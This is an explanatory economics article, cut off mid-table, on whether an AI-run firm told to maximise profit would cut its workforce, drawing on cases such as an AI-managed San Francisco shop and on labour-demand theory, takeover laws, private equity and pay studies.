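# Would an AI-run firm that maximises profit cut its workforce?

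## What an AI-run firm is and which decisions are at stake

An AI-run firm is one in which an AI system, rather than a person, makes the main decisions on spending, prices and staff. A few very small ones exist. Wages are among the largest costs of most firms, so a system told by the owners to maximise profit might lay off much of the workforce.

A profit goal does not by itself imply large layoffs. Workers cost money, but they also make and sell what the firm earns its money from, so cutting a job raises profit only if it saves more in wages than it loses in income. That depends on the firm's sales and on how cheaply it can get the same work done another way. It also depends on how the owners worded the target, since profit this quarter and profit over ten years can call for quite different staffing, and on outside limits such as employment law or customers who take their business elsewhere.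 Depending on these conditions, an AI system could cut deeply, leave the staff alone or hire. Hardly anyone has yet let an AI system control how many people a firm employs, so most of the evidence is indirect.

### Doing the work and setting the headcount

AI can do workers' tasks, such as writing code or answering customers' emails, and it can also decide how many workers a firm employs. Discussions of "AI layoffs" often fail to distinguish these roles, but a firm can use AI for either one alone. If a chatbot handles half of a support team's queries, a human manager may still decide whether to cut the team, give it other work or take on more customers. An AI system that controls a shop's staffing budget may be unable to do physical work such as stacking shelves.

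Eric Vaughan, chief executive of the business-software company IgniteTech, laid off nearly 80% of the staff because they would not take up AI fast enough (Lichtenberg, 2025, *This CEO laid off nearly 80% of his staff*). AI was the stated reason, but a human made the decision, and because the complaint was that employees were slow to use the tools, this is not clearly a case of software taking over people's tasks. At Andon Market, a San Francisco shop that a language model runs for the start-up Andon Labs, the model hired two full-time employees to do the physical work it could not do (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*). Here an AI system did control staffing and its decision added jobs, though the shop had no staff to cut when it started.

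Amjad Masad, who heads the coding-software company Replit, told the newsletter Platformer about an effort to build a "self-driving company". Replit's engineers look at code only when it is about to go live. Masad also sees a chief executive as "a kind of glorified router" and thinks software should take over most of the routing.

The two parts affect jobs in different ways. When AI gets better at a task, the value to the firm of the people who do it changes, whoever is in charge. Giving an AI system the staffing decision directly changes only who makes the calculation. If a company cuts staff after adopting AI, that is evidence of how the tools affect the value of labour, but rather weak evidence of what an AI system would do with the staffing budget. A firm with human executives and excellent AI tools might cut heavily, while one with an AI chief executive and poor tools might have no reason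 to.

### Three degrees of delegation

An AI manager is an AI system with authority over human workers, whether or not a person must approve its decisions. The approval requirement matters a great deal in practice. Delegation comes in three degrees: the system recommends, it decides subject to a person's approval, or it decides alone.

OpenExecutive, a program released in late August 2026, recommends decisions to a company's owner. Its developers reportedly built it to do the work of a chief executive after losing their jobs in what their employer called an "AI Transformation". TechRadar's *It allows workers to experiment with the same logic* gives this account but adds that nobody has named the employer and that the project's own materials do not present it as revenge, so the story may be partly legend. The code page for Sente Labs' *OpenExecutive* describes a single executive persona backed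 by eight specialist agents, which are programs that use a language model (here Anthropic's Claude) to carry out tasks. The specialists stand in for posts such as chief operating officer and general counsel. The program can draw on company documents and past decisions, and it could advise an owner to close an office or cut a team, but it cannot sign anything. The project bills it as "a senior advisor" (quoted by Downes, 2026, in *SenteLabsAI/OpenExecutive*), and a person must decide whether to take the advice and then answer for the result.

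An AI that only advises managers can still affect headcount. TechRadar's Eric Hal Schwartz suggests that executives may find a machine's apparent neutrality "rather convenient" when they want to cut a team. Executives who had already decided on layoffs could point to the AI's recommendation as support. A person would still make the formal decision, but the software would make the cuts easier to carry through. This argument is based on how people behave and has no data behind it, but it is a reason not to assume that a purely advisory AI is harmless.

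A system can make decisions subject to a person's approval. In a shop, for example, software may fill in next week's shifts for the store manager to check and publish. The system's choice is the default, and the manager only accepts or rejects it. How much protection this gives depends on how carefully the manager checks. A manager who approves two hundred changes without reading them has in effect let the system decide alone.

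Delivery and ride-hailing apps are an everyday example of systems that make decisions alone. Their drivers are gig workers, contractors who take work by the task. Algorithms hire, evaluate, pay and fire them without a human manager, according to Davis (2026), in *Beware of the billion-dollar business with zero employees*. Jerry Davis, a professor of business and sociology at the University of Michigan, criticises the practice.

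A change of settings can alter a product's degree of autonomy. By December 2026 customers could subscribe to a commercial version of the executive software, Open Executive, and choose how much it does without asking. On the "Careful" setting it asks before doing anything, on "Balanced" it does routine things and asks about the rest, and on "Hands-off" it does everything and tells the customer afterwards. Customers can add their own rules, such as requiring it to wait before paying any bill, and the company recommends "Careful" or "Balanced" while they are getting started. In a little over three months, the software had gone from advising to acting first and reporting later, if the customer chooses that. The company's examples include chasing failed payments and approving a marketing campaign, but not setting staffing levels.

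Firms can also set the degree of AI control separately for each decision. A blog post by Luna, the system that runs Andon Market, lists orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards, along with changes to employees' schedules, as things no human approved beforehand. Luna's *On Running a Real Business* is more cautious about firing, which it describes as technically possible but not something to do lightly. A language model's description of its own powers is weak evidence, but an actual case followed in August 2026, when the shop dismissed a worker for repeated lateness. KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* credits Luna with the decision. In the more detailed account in The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026), Luna recommended the dismissal only after Andon Labs had prompted a review, and humans at the lab then checked the recommendation and carried it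 out. That arrangement falls somewhere between advice and approval, well short of a system acting alone. KQED also calls the episode the first time an AI fired a human, which is true only if gig apps are excluded.

### Layoffs, dismissals and attrition

Jobs end in several ways, and only some of them shrink a firm. A layoff ends a job because the firm no longer wants the position filled. A dismissal ends one worker's employment over conduct or performance, and the firm usually hires a replacement. Attrition reduces headcount when workers leave and the firm does not replace them. Andon Market's case was a dismissal, because the shop objected to the worker's lateness and still wanted the job filled.

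The arithmetic is simple:

headcount at the end of the year = headcount at the start + hires − layoffs − dismissals − workers who leave by themselves

Three invented firms, each starting with 1,000 employees, show how far the terms can come apart.

| | Leave by themselves | Dismissals | Layoffs | Hires | Headcount after a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict warehouse | 100 | 300 | 0 | 400 | 1,000 |
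| Hiring freeze | 150 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 850 |
| Layoff round | 100 | 0 | 150 | 100 | 850 |

The strict warehouse dismisses 300 people but stays the same size because it replaces them all. The firm with the hiring freeze shrinks to the same size as the firm that laid off 150, without dismissing anyone. A large number of dismissals is therefore a sign of how a manager treats individual workers, but little evidence of how many workers that manager wants.

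Official figures can hide the difference. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) runs a monthly survey of hiring and departures, and BLS's *Data Definitions* puts firings for cause in the same category as layoffs, "Layoffs and Discharges". By that measure, the strict warehouse would appear to cut the most jobs of the three, with 300. The hiring freeze would not show up, although it is one of the likelier ways for AI managers to shrink their firms.

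An AI-run firm could plausibly cut its workforce through attrition. If 15% of staff leave each year and the firm replaces none of them, 1,000 employees fall to about 614 after three years, a cut of nearly 39% with no layoffs. A system with a long-term target might choose this over a round of layoffs. But the firm does not choose who leaves, and the people with the best offers elsewhere may well be the ones it most needs.

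Headcount also leaves out people who work for a firm without being its employees. BLS counts people on the payroll. Davis reports that DoorDash, the food-delivery company, has 23,700 employees and eight million drivers who are not employees, or about 340 drivers for each employee. DoorDash could cut off 100,000 drivers and its headcount would still be 23,700.

Davis builds a much more pessimistic forecast on this. Companies first learned to contract out production, as Nike did, and platforms then let them contract labour by the task, so a firm can rent nearly every input it once employed. Davis expects that adding AI systems to coordinate the contracts will produce an "algorithmic corporation" that has no employees and pursues shareholder value as single-mindedly as the AI in Nick Bostrom's thought experiment, which turns the planet into paper clips.

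The platforms support a narrower claim than that. A firm that replaces employees with contractors cuts its headcount but not the number of people who do its work. This change in the terms of work may be bad for the workers, who lose the minimum wage and other protections, but a firm can make it whether or not machines can do the job. DoorDash, which has gone about as far in this direction as any firm, still employs 23,700 people. Davis gives no example of an AI system cutting a firm to zero employees, and presents the algorithmic corporation as a warning about what governments might allow.

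### Where things stand in late 2026

Software that manages workers, usually called algorithmic management, is already common. It does part or all of a manager's work of instructing, monitoring or evaluating workers. It may include AI but need not (OECD, *Algorithmic management in the workplace*, 2025), and a plain scheduling program can qualify. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, surveyed mid-level managers in six countries, and 90% of those in the United States said their firm used at least one such tool.

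OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* lists the fifteen uses the survey asked about, including allocating schedules, tracking location, setting targets and sanctioning poor performance. None of the fifteen is deciding how many people to employ, so the widespread kind of AI manager works with a headcount that someone else has set.

Systems with wider powers are rare, and the businesses they run are tiny. Andon Labs has put language models in charge of vending machines, the San Francisco shop and a café in Sweden, and as of 2 December 2026 KQED still described Luna as the shop's manager. People do the physical work in all of these businesses. In the shop, Andon Labs is formally the employer, and the staff have guaranteed pay and full legal protections. So a legal person, meaning a human or company that can legally make contracts, is still the employer and can overrule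 the AI manager.

Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, expects this to change quickly. Lichtenberg reported from a Fortune conference in June 2026 that Petersson put a vending-machine operation at zero years from complete replacement by AI, something like Walmart at two and health care at five. The forecast comes from someone whose company exists to run these experiments, and Petersson conceded in the same talk that AI performs better in simpler operations. A system running a shop with two employees also has very few jobs to cut.

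Petersson suggested that large companies let an AI run a shadow copy of the business alongside the real one and see where it fails. Such a trial would produce better evidence without anyone losing a job. The owners would learn what staffing level the AI would choose given a real firm's accounts, but not how employees and customers would respond to the cuts, which partly determines the profit from a layoff.

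## The profit calculation behind a headcount decision

Economists have a standard rule for weighing a worker's cost against the income the worker brings in. The rule is hard to apply, mainly because the answer depends on how much more customers would buy at a lower price, which a firm can only estimate.

### How many people to employ

A firm makes the most profit by adding workers as long as each one brings in more than they cost. In an invented bicycle workshop, each mechanic costs $60,000 a year. The first brings in $110,000 after parts, the second $90,000, the third $70,000 and the fourth $50,000, because the workshop does the best-paid repairs first. With three mechanics, the workshop has $90,000 left after wages for rent and profit. With two or four it has $80,000, so employing three is the most profitable.

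Judging by average income per mechanic can lead a workshop to employ too many people. Four mechanics bring in an average of $80,000 each, well above their cost, yet the fourth loses the workshop $10,000 a year. Looking only at costs can lead it to employ too few, since laying off the third mechanic saves $60,000 in wages but loses $70,000 in income. An AI system instructed to cut costs would make that layoff, but one with a profit mandate, an instruction to make profit its main goal, would not, provided it had decent figures for what each mechanic brings in.

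Angrist (2024), in *Labor Demand*, a set of lecture notes for an economics course at MIT, writes the rule as

p × f′(L) = w

where p is the price of the product, f′(L) is the extra output from one more worker when the firm already has L of them, and w is the wage. This version suits a firm too small to affect the market price. A larger firm has to lower its price to sell more, and it loses money on the units it would have sold anyway. For such a firm the left side shrinks by a factor of (1 − 1/e). Here e is the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. At an elasticity of 2, a worker who makes $100,000 worth of extra goods adds only $50,000 to revenue.

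AI can raise or lower the most profitable headcount. Suppose a diagnostic tool lets every mechanic do 25% more repairs at the old price. The fourth mechanic would then bring in $62,500, enough to cover the cost of the job. But if every workshop in town buys the same tool and the price of a repair falls by 35%, the third mechanic brings in about $57,000 and the workshop makes more profit with two.

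### When AI takes over part of the work

The diagnostic tool helps mechanics do their jobs, but AI can also replace them in some tasks. Economists analyse this by dividing production into tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Automation and New Tasks* (2019) examines how demand for labour changes as machines take over some tasks and people gain new ones. Two effects matter most to a single firm. The displacement effect is the fall in labour needed when machines take over tasks and output stays the same. The scale effect is the rise in labour needed when lower costs let the firm sell more.

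For example, a firm with 100 workers at $60,000 each and no other costs spends $6 million a year. AI then takes over 40% of the tasks at a quarter of the wage cost. That work used to cost $2.4 million and now costs $0.6 million, so the firm's total cost falls to $4.2 million and each unit of output costs 30% less. The firm now needs only 60 workers to produce the same output, which is the displacement effect.

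Now let the price fall in step with the cost, by 30%. Sales grow by a factor of 0.70^(−e), and the staff needed grow with them:

headcount = 60 × 0.70^(−e)

The table gives the results. The last column covers a more expensive AI that takes over the same tasks at 70% of the wage cost.

| Demand elasticity (e) | Sales (before = 100) | Headcount, AI at 25% of wage cost | Headcount, AI at 70% of wage cost |
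|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (sales cannot grow) | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 120 | 72 | 64 |
| 1 | 143 | 86 | 68 |
| 2 | 204 | 122 | 77 |

(The sales column is for the cheaper AI.) The same technology in the same firm removes 40 jobs or adds 22, depending on how strongly customers respond to price. At an elasticity of about 1.43, sales grow by two-thirds and the firm still needs its original 100 people.

A well-known version of this argument, Bessen's *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (2019), puts the break-even elasticity of demand at exactly 1. It assumes that technology raises output per worker and that competition passes the whole saving on to customers, so employment grows if the elasticity is above 1 and shrinks if it is below. The break-even is higher in the worked example because the firm has to pay for the AI. Labour per unit falls by 40%, but the price falls by only 30%. With the more expensive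 AI, the price falls by only 12% and the break-even rises to about 4.

For a given set of automated tasks, cheap AI is better for jobs than expensive AI. A simulation in *Displacement Is Endogenous* (Fofanah, 2026) points the same way. In an artificial labour market of 25 firms and 300 human job seekers, AI workers at 70% of the human wage left 12.2 fewer people in work. AI workers at the full human wage left 27.7 fewer, because the firms had no savings to expand with. Part of that loss arises because the simulated AI workers apply for jobs more easily than people do. The parameters are also invented, so the result illustrates the mechanism but is not a forecast.

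At a demand elasticity of 2, a firm that maximises profit would lower its price rather than keep the price up and pocket the saving from AI. A firm with control over its price and a constant demand elasticity e maximises profit by charging e/(e − 1) times its unit cost, which is double the unit cost when e is 2. Before AI, the firm earns $12 million in revenue and $6 million in profit. If it keeps the old price and lays off 40 people, profit rises to $7.8 million. If it cuts the price by 30% and grows to 122 people, profit rises to about $8.6 million.

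The layoffs therefore raise profit, but less than growth does. An AI system that controls headcount and takes the sales forecast as given would find only the layoffs, because it cannot change the price. What the owners let the system control may matter as much as how they word its goal.

The rows for elasticities of 1 and below describe a competitive industry in which every firm has the AI, rivals force the price down, and each firm keeps its share of the market. They don't apply to a firm that sets its own price. As Angrist points out, such a firm never chooses to operate where demand is that unresponsive, since it could make more profit by charging more and selling less. An early adopter of the AI in a competitive industry can undercut the others and take their customers, so its sales respond far more to price than the industry's do. It might hire while the industry as a whole cuts jobs.

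### What makes headcount sensitive

The Hicks-Marshall rules, named after the economists John Hicks and Alfred Marshall, cover the more general case in which a firm can shift gradually between labour and other inputs. Under these rules, employment reacts more strongly to a change in wages when machines can easily replace people, when customers are sensitive to price, and when other inputs are easy to buy in quantity. The reaction is also stronger when labour makes up a larger share of total cost, but only if customers switch away from the product more readily than the firm switches away from labour.

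Elastic demand plays opposite parts when wages rise and when AI gets cheaper. A wage rise makes the product dearer, so price-sensitive customers leave and take jobs with them. Cheaper AI makes the product cheaper, so the same customers arrive and bring jobs. Angrist's notes give a formula for the second case. For a 1% change in the price of the other input, headcount changes by

(1 − s) × (σ − e) per cent

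where s is labour's share of cost and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how readily the firm swaps one input for the other. If labour is 70% of cost, σ is 2 and e is 1, a 10% fall in the price of AI cuts headcount by about 3%. Raise e to 3 and the same price fall adds about 3%. The formula assumes that the firm can scale up without its unit costs rising, and it holds for small changes, so it is a guide to direction more than to the size of an abrupt shift.

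Nobody can read σ or e from a firm's accounts, and e changes over time. In Bessen's history of American manufacturing, output per worker in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold during the nineteenth century and consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so the mills needed more than three times the labour. Employment later fell, from over 300,000 production workers in broadwoven textile mills in 1958 to 16,000 in 2011, partly because of foreign competition. Bessen's explanation for both changes is that demand is elastic while most people cannot afford what they want and becomes inelastic once they have most of it. By that logic, AI might add jobs in a service that many people now go without because of its price, and cut them in a service such as payroll processing, which a company needs once a month however cheap it gets.

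### What the worked example leaves out

The figure of 60 workers assumes that 40% of the tasks take up 40% of the labour. This is reasonable if the firm can split jobs up. A help desk can send password resets to software and give the remaining queries to a smaller team. A lawyer who has to know the documents to question a witness cannot so easily hand the reading to software. *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) models this difference. When tasks can be separated, AI narrows the job, and employment falls if demand for the product is inelastic enough. When they cannot, AI makes the worker better at the job and the firm still needs the worker.

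*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. When tasks depend on one another, automating some of them lets people concentrate on the rest and makes doing the rest well more valuable. Adding up the automated tasks, as the example does, then overstates the number of jobs lost. Both papers are theoretical, and neither establishes how many real jobs belong in each group, but they give a profit-maximiser a reason to distrust a layoff plan based on a list of automatable tasks.

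The example also assumes that nobody checks the AI's work. In *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026), a firm automates a task only if computing plus human review and correction costs less than having a person do it. Suppose checking takes a fifth of the time the task used to take. The old output now needs 68 people, and the unit cost falls only to 0.78. Headcount is then 68 if sales cannot grow and about 112 at an elasticity of 2, compared with 60 and 122 without checking. Checking makes both the cuts and the growth smaller. The costs of fitting AI into the business have a comparable effect. In *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), these costs rise as the firm automates more, so it may stop well before automating everything AI could do.

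A 40% saving, which amounts to a 67% rise in output per worker, is also large compared with the gains in most studies so far. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the usual gain on individual tasks at 20–60% in controlled studies and 15–30% in most experiments at real workplaces. Those experiments used earlier tools, and a firm that hands whole tasks to agents may save more than one whose employees use an assistant. But an AI-run firm that cut its workforce expecting a 40% saving and got 20% would have laid off people it needed.

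The most important omission for layoffs is time. Costs can fall within weeks, while new customers take months or years to find, so a firm that will eventually need 122 people may need only 60 at first. In Esposito and Zhang's simulations of a whole economy, a sudden gain in AI efficiency cuts paid hours by 4.6% at once, because existing products take time to expand. When the same gain spreads over seven years, hours dip by about a quarter of a per cent and recover. A single firm faces the same delay between savings and sales, so a system with a quarterly profit target could lay off 40 people in the spring and have to hire more than 60 later.

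Over a longer period, people may also find work that did not exist before. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the reinstatement effect, which the example leaves out. The effect is not automatic. Using industry data, they attribute the slow growth of employment in the three decades before 2019 partly to faster displacement and partly to weaker reinstatement.

### The cost of changing headcount

The rule for the best headcount leaves out adjustment costs, which are the one-off costs of changing headcount, such as severance, hiring and training. These costs can make it profitable to keep someone who has nothing to do.

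Suppose an idle worker costs $60,000 a year, or $5,000 a month. Severance is $30,000, and there is a 60% chance that the firm will need someone in the job again and pay $25,000 to recruit and train them. The expected cost of the layoff is

$30,000 + 0.6 × $25,000 = $45,000

which is nine months of the idle worker's pay. The layoff pays only if the worker would otherwise be idle for more than nine months. If the firm were certain never to need the job again, the threshold would be six months. If the worker were only half idle, and still earned the firm $2,500 a month, it would be eighteen.

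Often nobody knows how long the slack will last, and waiting to find out can save money. Say the firm will learn in three months whether the work is coming back, with the same 60% chance that it is. Laying the worker off today costs $45,000 on average. Keeping the worker for three months costs $15,000, plus a 40% chance of paying severance after all, for an average of $27,000. Waiting is cheaper as long as the firm finds out within about six and a half months.

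The figures leave out the possibly large effect on remaining staff and customers, and the knowledge that leaves with the worker.

Attrition avoids most of these costs. At an elasticity of 1, the 100-person firm needs 86 people. If 15 people leave voluntarily each year, the surplus of 14 is gone in about eleven months. Over that time the firm employs an average of seven surplus people, which costs roughly $390,000. Laying off all 14 on the first day would cost $420,000 in severance. The firm would also have to replace the 14 people who leave voluntarily over the next eleven months, at $25,000 each. That adds $350,000, for a total of $770,000, about twice the cost of attrition.

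Immediate layoffs become cheaper than attrition when the firm needs a deep cut. If sales cannot grow and the firm has 40 people too many, attrition takes two years and eight months and costs $3.2 million in idle pay, while immediate layoffs cost $2.2 million. The cheapest option on these numbers is to lay off 26 people and let the other 14 jobs go by attrition, for about $1.8 million. Each layoff costs $55,000, or eleven months' pay, made up of $30,000 in severance and $25,000 to replace somebody who leaves later. It therefore saves money only for jobs that attrition would take more than eleven months to remove. These figures assume that staff can move into the jobs that fall vacant. If the people leaving are senior engineers and the surplus is in the call centre, the firm saves much less.

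The pattern fits the best evidence on AI coding tools. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) found that firms hired fewer programmers but did not lay more off. Adjustment costs also explain why a barrier to layoffs may save fewer jobs than the layoffs it prevents. Firms in Fofanah's simulation dismiss a person when replacing them with AI would save more in wages over twelve periods than the firing costs. With a human wage of 1 and an AI wage of 0.7, the saving is 3.6, so a firing cost of 2 does not stop the dismissals and a firing cost of 8 stops them all. Even with no dismissals, 5.0 fewer people have jobs than in the market without AI, because AI workers take openings that people would have filled.

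### Fewer managers, larger teams

The cost of a worker includes a share of the cost of supervising them, which AI may greatly reduce. The number of people one manager can supervise is called the span of control. *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production* (Garicano, 2000) is an influential account of why firms have layers. In this account, workers learn to handle common problems and pass unusual ones up to specialists, so that nobody has to learn everything. The number of workers a specialist can support depends on how often they need help and how long each request takes.

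Suppose each worker takes up a tenth of a manager's time, so one manager can supervise ten. Ignoring the managers' own managers, a firm with 1,000 workers paid $60,000 each needs 100 managers, paid $100,000 each. Supervision adds $10,000 to the cost of each worker, for a total of $70,000. If software halves the manager's time each worker needs, the firm can run with 50 managers, and the total falls to $65,000 per worker.

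With sales fixed, headcount drops from 1,100 to 1,050, and all the lost jobs are managers' jobs. But the labour-demand rule now gives a different result for every team, because an additional employee costs $65,000 a year instead of $70,000. A shop where one more employee would bring in $67,000 a year now has a reason to hire. If the firm passes the saving on to customers and demand elasticity is 1, it ends up with about 1,077 workers and 54 managers, or 1,131 people in all, more than it started with. Headcount grows at a lower elasticity than in the earlier example because managers cost more than workers, so removing one cuts costs by a larger percentage than it cuts headcount. These figures assume the software is free. If it costs $2,500 per worker, the total is about 1,089, slightly below the original 1,100.

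Whole firms may become worth enlarging for a related reason. *The Headless Firm* (2026) draws on the economist Oliver Williamson's idea that each layer of management loses some of what senior managers intend. If every layer passes on 90%, three layers deliver 73% and two deliver 81%. When each manager supervises more people, a firm needs fewer layers and loses less, so it can grow larger and still function. The paper adds that this growth is limited in fields such as medicine or software, where knowledge goes out of date quickly and a larger firm has more internal systems to keep rewriting.

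How many workers one manager can supervise is in dispute. *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* (Farach, 2026) models supervision as including consequential decisions about each worker that somebody has to think through and that AI cannot speed up. If these decisions take 4% of a manager's time per worker, a manager can supervise at most 25 workers, whatever the software, and the firm of 1,000 always needs at least 40 managers. Farach assumes this minimum time and does not measure it. If it were zero, the number of workers per manager could grow without limit.

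Xu, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy*, build on Garicano's model and find that the span of control, the number of workers each expert supports, initially narrows. When AI takes over front-line work, the firm at first needs fewer workers but about as many experts, because AI makes confident mistakes that experts have to catch. The firm needs fewer experts only when the AI improves further. Xu and colleagues therefore regard early cuts to senior staff as counterproductive, since the firm would lose the people who handle exceptions and check quality while it still depends on them.

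## How an AI manager's choices could differ from a human manager's

The rule for the most profitable headcount assumes a manager who cares only about profit. Human managers also care about their colleagues, their own standing and an easy working life. They also often have little of their own money at stake. In a sample of large US public companies, nine in ten chief executives owned less than 5% of the shares (Bertrand and Mullainathan, *Enjoying the Quiet Life?*, 2003). An executive with a stake that small loses almost nothing personally by keeping ten people too many.

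An AI manager told to maximise profit may not share the motives that lead human managers to protect some jobs, in which case it would cut some of those jobs. Researchers have only begun to test how language models behave when profit is their main goal. But human managers also cut jobs they should keep, and an AI manager may make mistakes of its own.

### Too many staff, or too few

Managerial slack is staff or spending that managers keep although profit would be higher without it. Some of it comes from empire building, where managers enlarge the firm because running a bigger one brings prestige. Bertrand and Mullainathan contrast this with the "quiet life", a phrase they take from the economist John Hicks, in which managers put off difficult tasks. Layoffs are among the most difficult, because managers have to choose who goes, face the union and then work with those who remain. Empire building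 leaves a firm with too many people throughout, while managers who want a quiet life keep too many in old operations and perhaps hire too few for new ones, since opening a factory is also hard work.

Some human managers cut too much. Retailers commonly reduce staff hours when sales are down and the quarterly report is due, to improve the figures, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the University of Pennsylvania's business school. Marshall Fisher, who studies retail operations there, calls this understandable, because executives of listed companies must consider the earnings report. But temporary cuts often become permanent. Executives may also cut because their rivals have, since a board is less likely to blame them for a mistake the whole industry made. They may also hope investors will approve.

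An AI manager has no career to protect, so it has one less reason than a human manager to copy rivals. But if competing firms use the same model and give it similar instructions, they may all get the same staffing advice in the same month.

Owners have sometimes pushed managers harder to maximise profit, and lawmakers have sometimes reduced that pressure. The effects of these changes on jobs and pay are the nearest thing to evidence on what a manager without loyalty to staff would do.

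### When takeovers became harder

In a hostile takeover, a buyer acquires a company against its managers' wishes and often replaces them. The threat of a takeover gives managers a reason to keep profits up. Between 1985 and 1991, thirty US states weakened that threat with "business combination" laws. These laws made a buyer wait three to five years before merging with the company or selling its assets, unless the company's board had agreed beforehand. Buyers often relied on such sales to pay for the purchase, so takeovers became harder to finance.

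Each state's law covered companies incorporated there, wherever their factories were. This let Bertrand and Mullainathan compare, for example, two plants in New York, one owned by a company incorporated in Delaware and the other by one incorporated in California. Both plants faced the same local economy, but only the first company's managers gained protection when Delaware passed its law in 1988. The data contain 224,188 yearly observations of US manufacturing plants from 1976 to 1995.

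With the laws in place, production workers' wages rose by about 1% and office workers' by about 4%. The share of plants that companies closed or sold each year fell by about two percentage points, from about 9%. The share they opened or bought fell by nearly as much, from about 6.5%. Total employment in the protected firms did not change measurably. Productivity fell, and the return on capital fell by a little under one percentage point. The result for production workers' wages is the least certain, because it loses statistical significance when the comparison includes only states that eventually passed a law.

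Protected managers kept old plants and opened fewer new ones, which fits the quiet-life explanation better than empire building. The result suggests that a manager with no attachment to staff would close more plants and open more. For a company with 100 plants, that means roughly two extra closures or sales a year and two extra openings or purchases, with the total number of jobs about the same. The new jobs wouldn't help people at the closed plants, who may live hundreds of miles away.

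Administrative offices were an exception. Their staff grew by roughly a tenth after the laws, though this estimate rests on only four years of census data. If it is right, an AI manager looking for slack would find more of it at head office than on the factory floor.

The laws changed how much pressure human managers were under, but even managers under heavy pressure dislike firing people. The study therefore compares more slack with less, and cannot show the effect of removing it altogether.

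### What new owners do

Private equity buyouts change more at once. Investors buy a company largely with borrowed money, tie its managers' pay to the value of the shares, supervise them through a small board and later sell. *The (Heterogeneous) Economic Effects of Private Equity Buyouts* (Davis, Haltiwanger and colleagues, 2025) compared about 3,600 US firms bought out between 1980 and 2011 with firms of similar age and size in the same industry that never had a buyout. The table gives the change in jobs over two years, relative to those other firms.

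| Seller | Change in jobs | Change without sites bought or sold |
|---|---|---|
| Stock-market shareholders | −11.9% | −10.6% |
| Private owners | +14.9% | +4.7% |
| A company selling one of its divisions | −0.2% | −5.3% |
| Another private equity group | +10.6% | +6.6% |
| All buyouts | −1.8% | −2.3% |

The average effect in the bottom row is statistically indistinguishable from zero, but it combines large cuts in listed companies with growth in private ones, even though the investors had the same goal in both. Davis and colleagues had expected this kind of difference. A listed company has thousands of small shareholders, none of whom gains much by monitoring it for waste, so waste builds up. A private company's owners usually watch it closely but may struggle to raise money to expand, which a buyout can provide.

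For an AI manager told to maximise profit, the scope for job cuts would also depend on the firm it took over. A listed company with a large head office has more to cut than a family firm that has turned customers away for lack of money. Even among the listed companies, the average fall in employment was about one job in eight, much less than "most of the workforce".

Private equity is an imperfect stand-in for an AI manager because it relies heavily on debt. Interest payments force a company to find cash quickly, whereas an AI-run firm need not have any debt. Private equity buyers may also pick listed companies that were about to shrink anyway, and comparing those companies with others of similar age, size and industry cannot rule that out. The effect on jobs also varies between private equity groups, and the differences persist over the years, so managers with the same profit goal can still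 behave differently. AI managers from different developers might differ too.

CEPR, a Washington think tank, read an earlier version of the study as even worse news for workers than the team's previous one.

### Cutting pay instead of jobs

A manager can also raise profit by paying people less, without reducing headcount. Acemoglu, He and le Maire (2025), in *Eclipse of Rent-Sharing*, studied what happens when a chief executive with a business degree takes over from one without. Within five years, workers' earnings were 6% lower in US listed companies and wages 3% lower in Danish firms than they would otherwise have been. Profits rose, with return on assets up by about 1.5 percentage points in both countries. The new managers had no detectable effect on employment, output, investment or productivity.

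Firms might hire managers with business degrees because they are already in trouble. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore looked separately at cases where the previous chief executive had retired or, in Denmark, died. They also used the fact that boards with more MBA holders are more likely to appoint someone with a business degree. The results held up in both analyses.

Danish export data suggest how managers with business degrees saved on wages. When foreign demand for a firm's products rose for reasons outside its control, managers without business degrees raised wages by 1.7% for every 10% rise in value added per worker, while those with business degrees did not raise them. When exports fell, the two groups behaved alike, presumably because cutting pay outright is difficult. So the savings came mostly from withholding raises.

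This is hard to reconcile with the labour-demand rule, under which a firm should hire more workers when they become cheaper. A possible explanation is that the old managers paid the going wage plus a share of the profits, but decided how many people to hire as if they paid only the going wage. Removing the profit share would then make the owners richer without changing the number of workers that maximises profit.

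An AI manager with no loyalty to staff might cut pay before jobs. For a firm with 100 workers at $60,000 each, paying 6% less saves $360,000 a year, as much as cutting six jobs, without losing those workers' output. Some evidence suggests that workers would accept this. In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025), a test that used the video game Minecraft as its workplace, people under AI management accepted lower pay without losing motivation, though playing a game differs from holding a long-term job. But in the firms that Acemoglu and colleagues studied, more workers left after the change of manager, especially the better paid.

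"Eclipse of Rent-Sharing", a study of managers in the US and Denmark, attributes the lower pay under managers with business degrees to ideas taught in business schools, above all that a company exists for its shareholders and that workers are a cost to reduce. Danish managers who had studied only economics had no similar effect on pay. If this explanation is right, an AI manager's treatment of staff may depend more on the attitudes in its training and instructions than on how well it can calculate.

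### Payroll is exact, lost sales are not

An AI manager that looks only at the figures, with no loyalty to staff or wish to avoid hard decisions, can still get headcount wrong. The wages saved by a layoff are exact and appear at once, while the lost sales and knowledge come later and are hard to trace to the layoff.

Say a shop assistant costs $10,000 a quarter. After the shop cuts the job, queues grow and regular customers gradually go elsewhere.

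| Quarter after the cut | Wages saved | Profit lost on missing sales | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10,000 | $2,000 | +$8,000 |
| 2 | $10,000 | $6,000 | +$12,000 |
| 3 | $10,000 | $12,000 | +$10,000 |
| 4 | $10,000 | $16,000 | +$4,000 |
| 5 | $10,000 | $16,000 | −$2,000 |
| 6 | $10,000 | $16,000 | −$8,000 |

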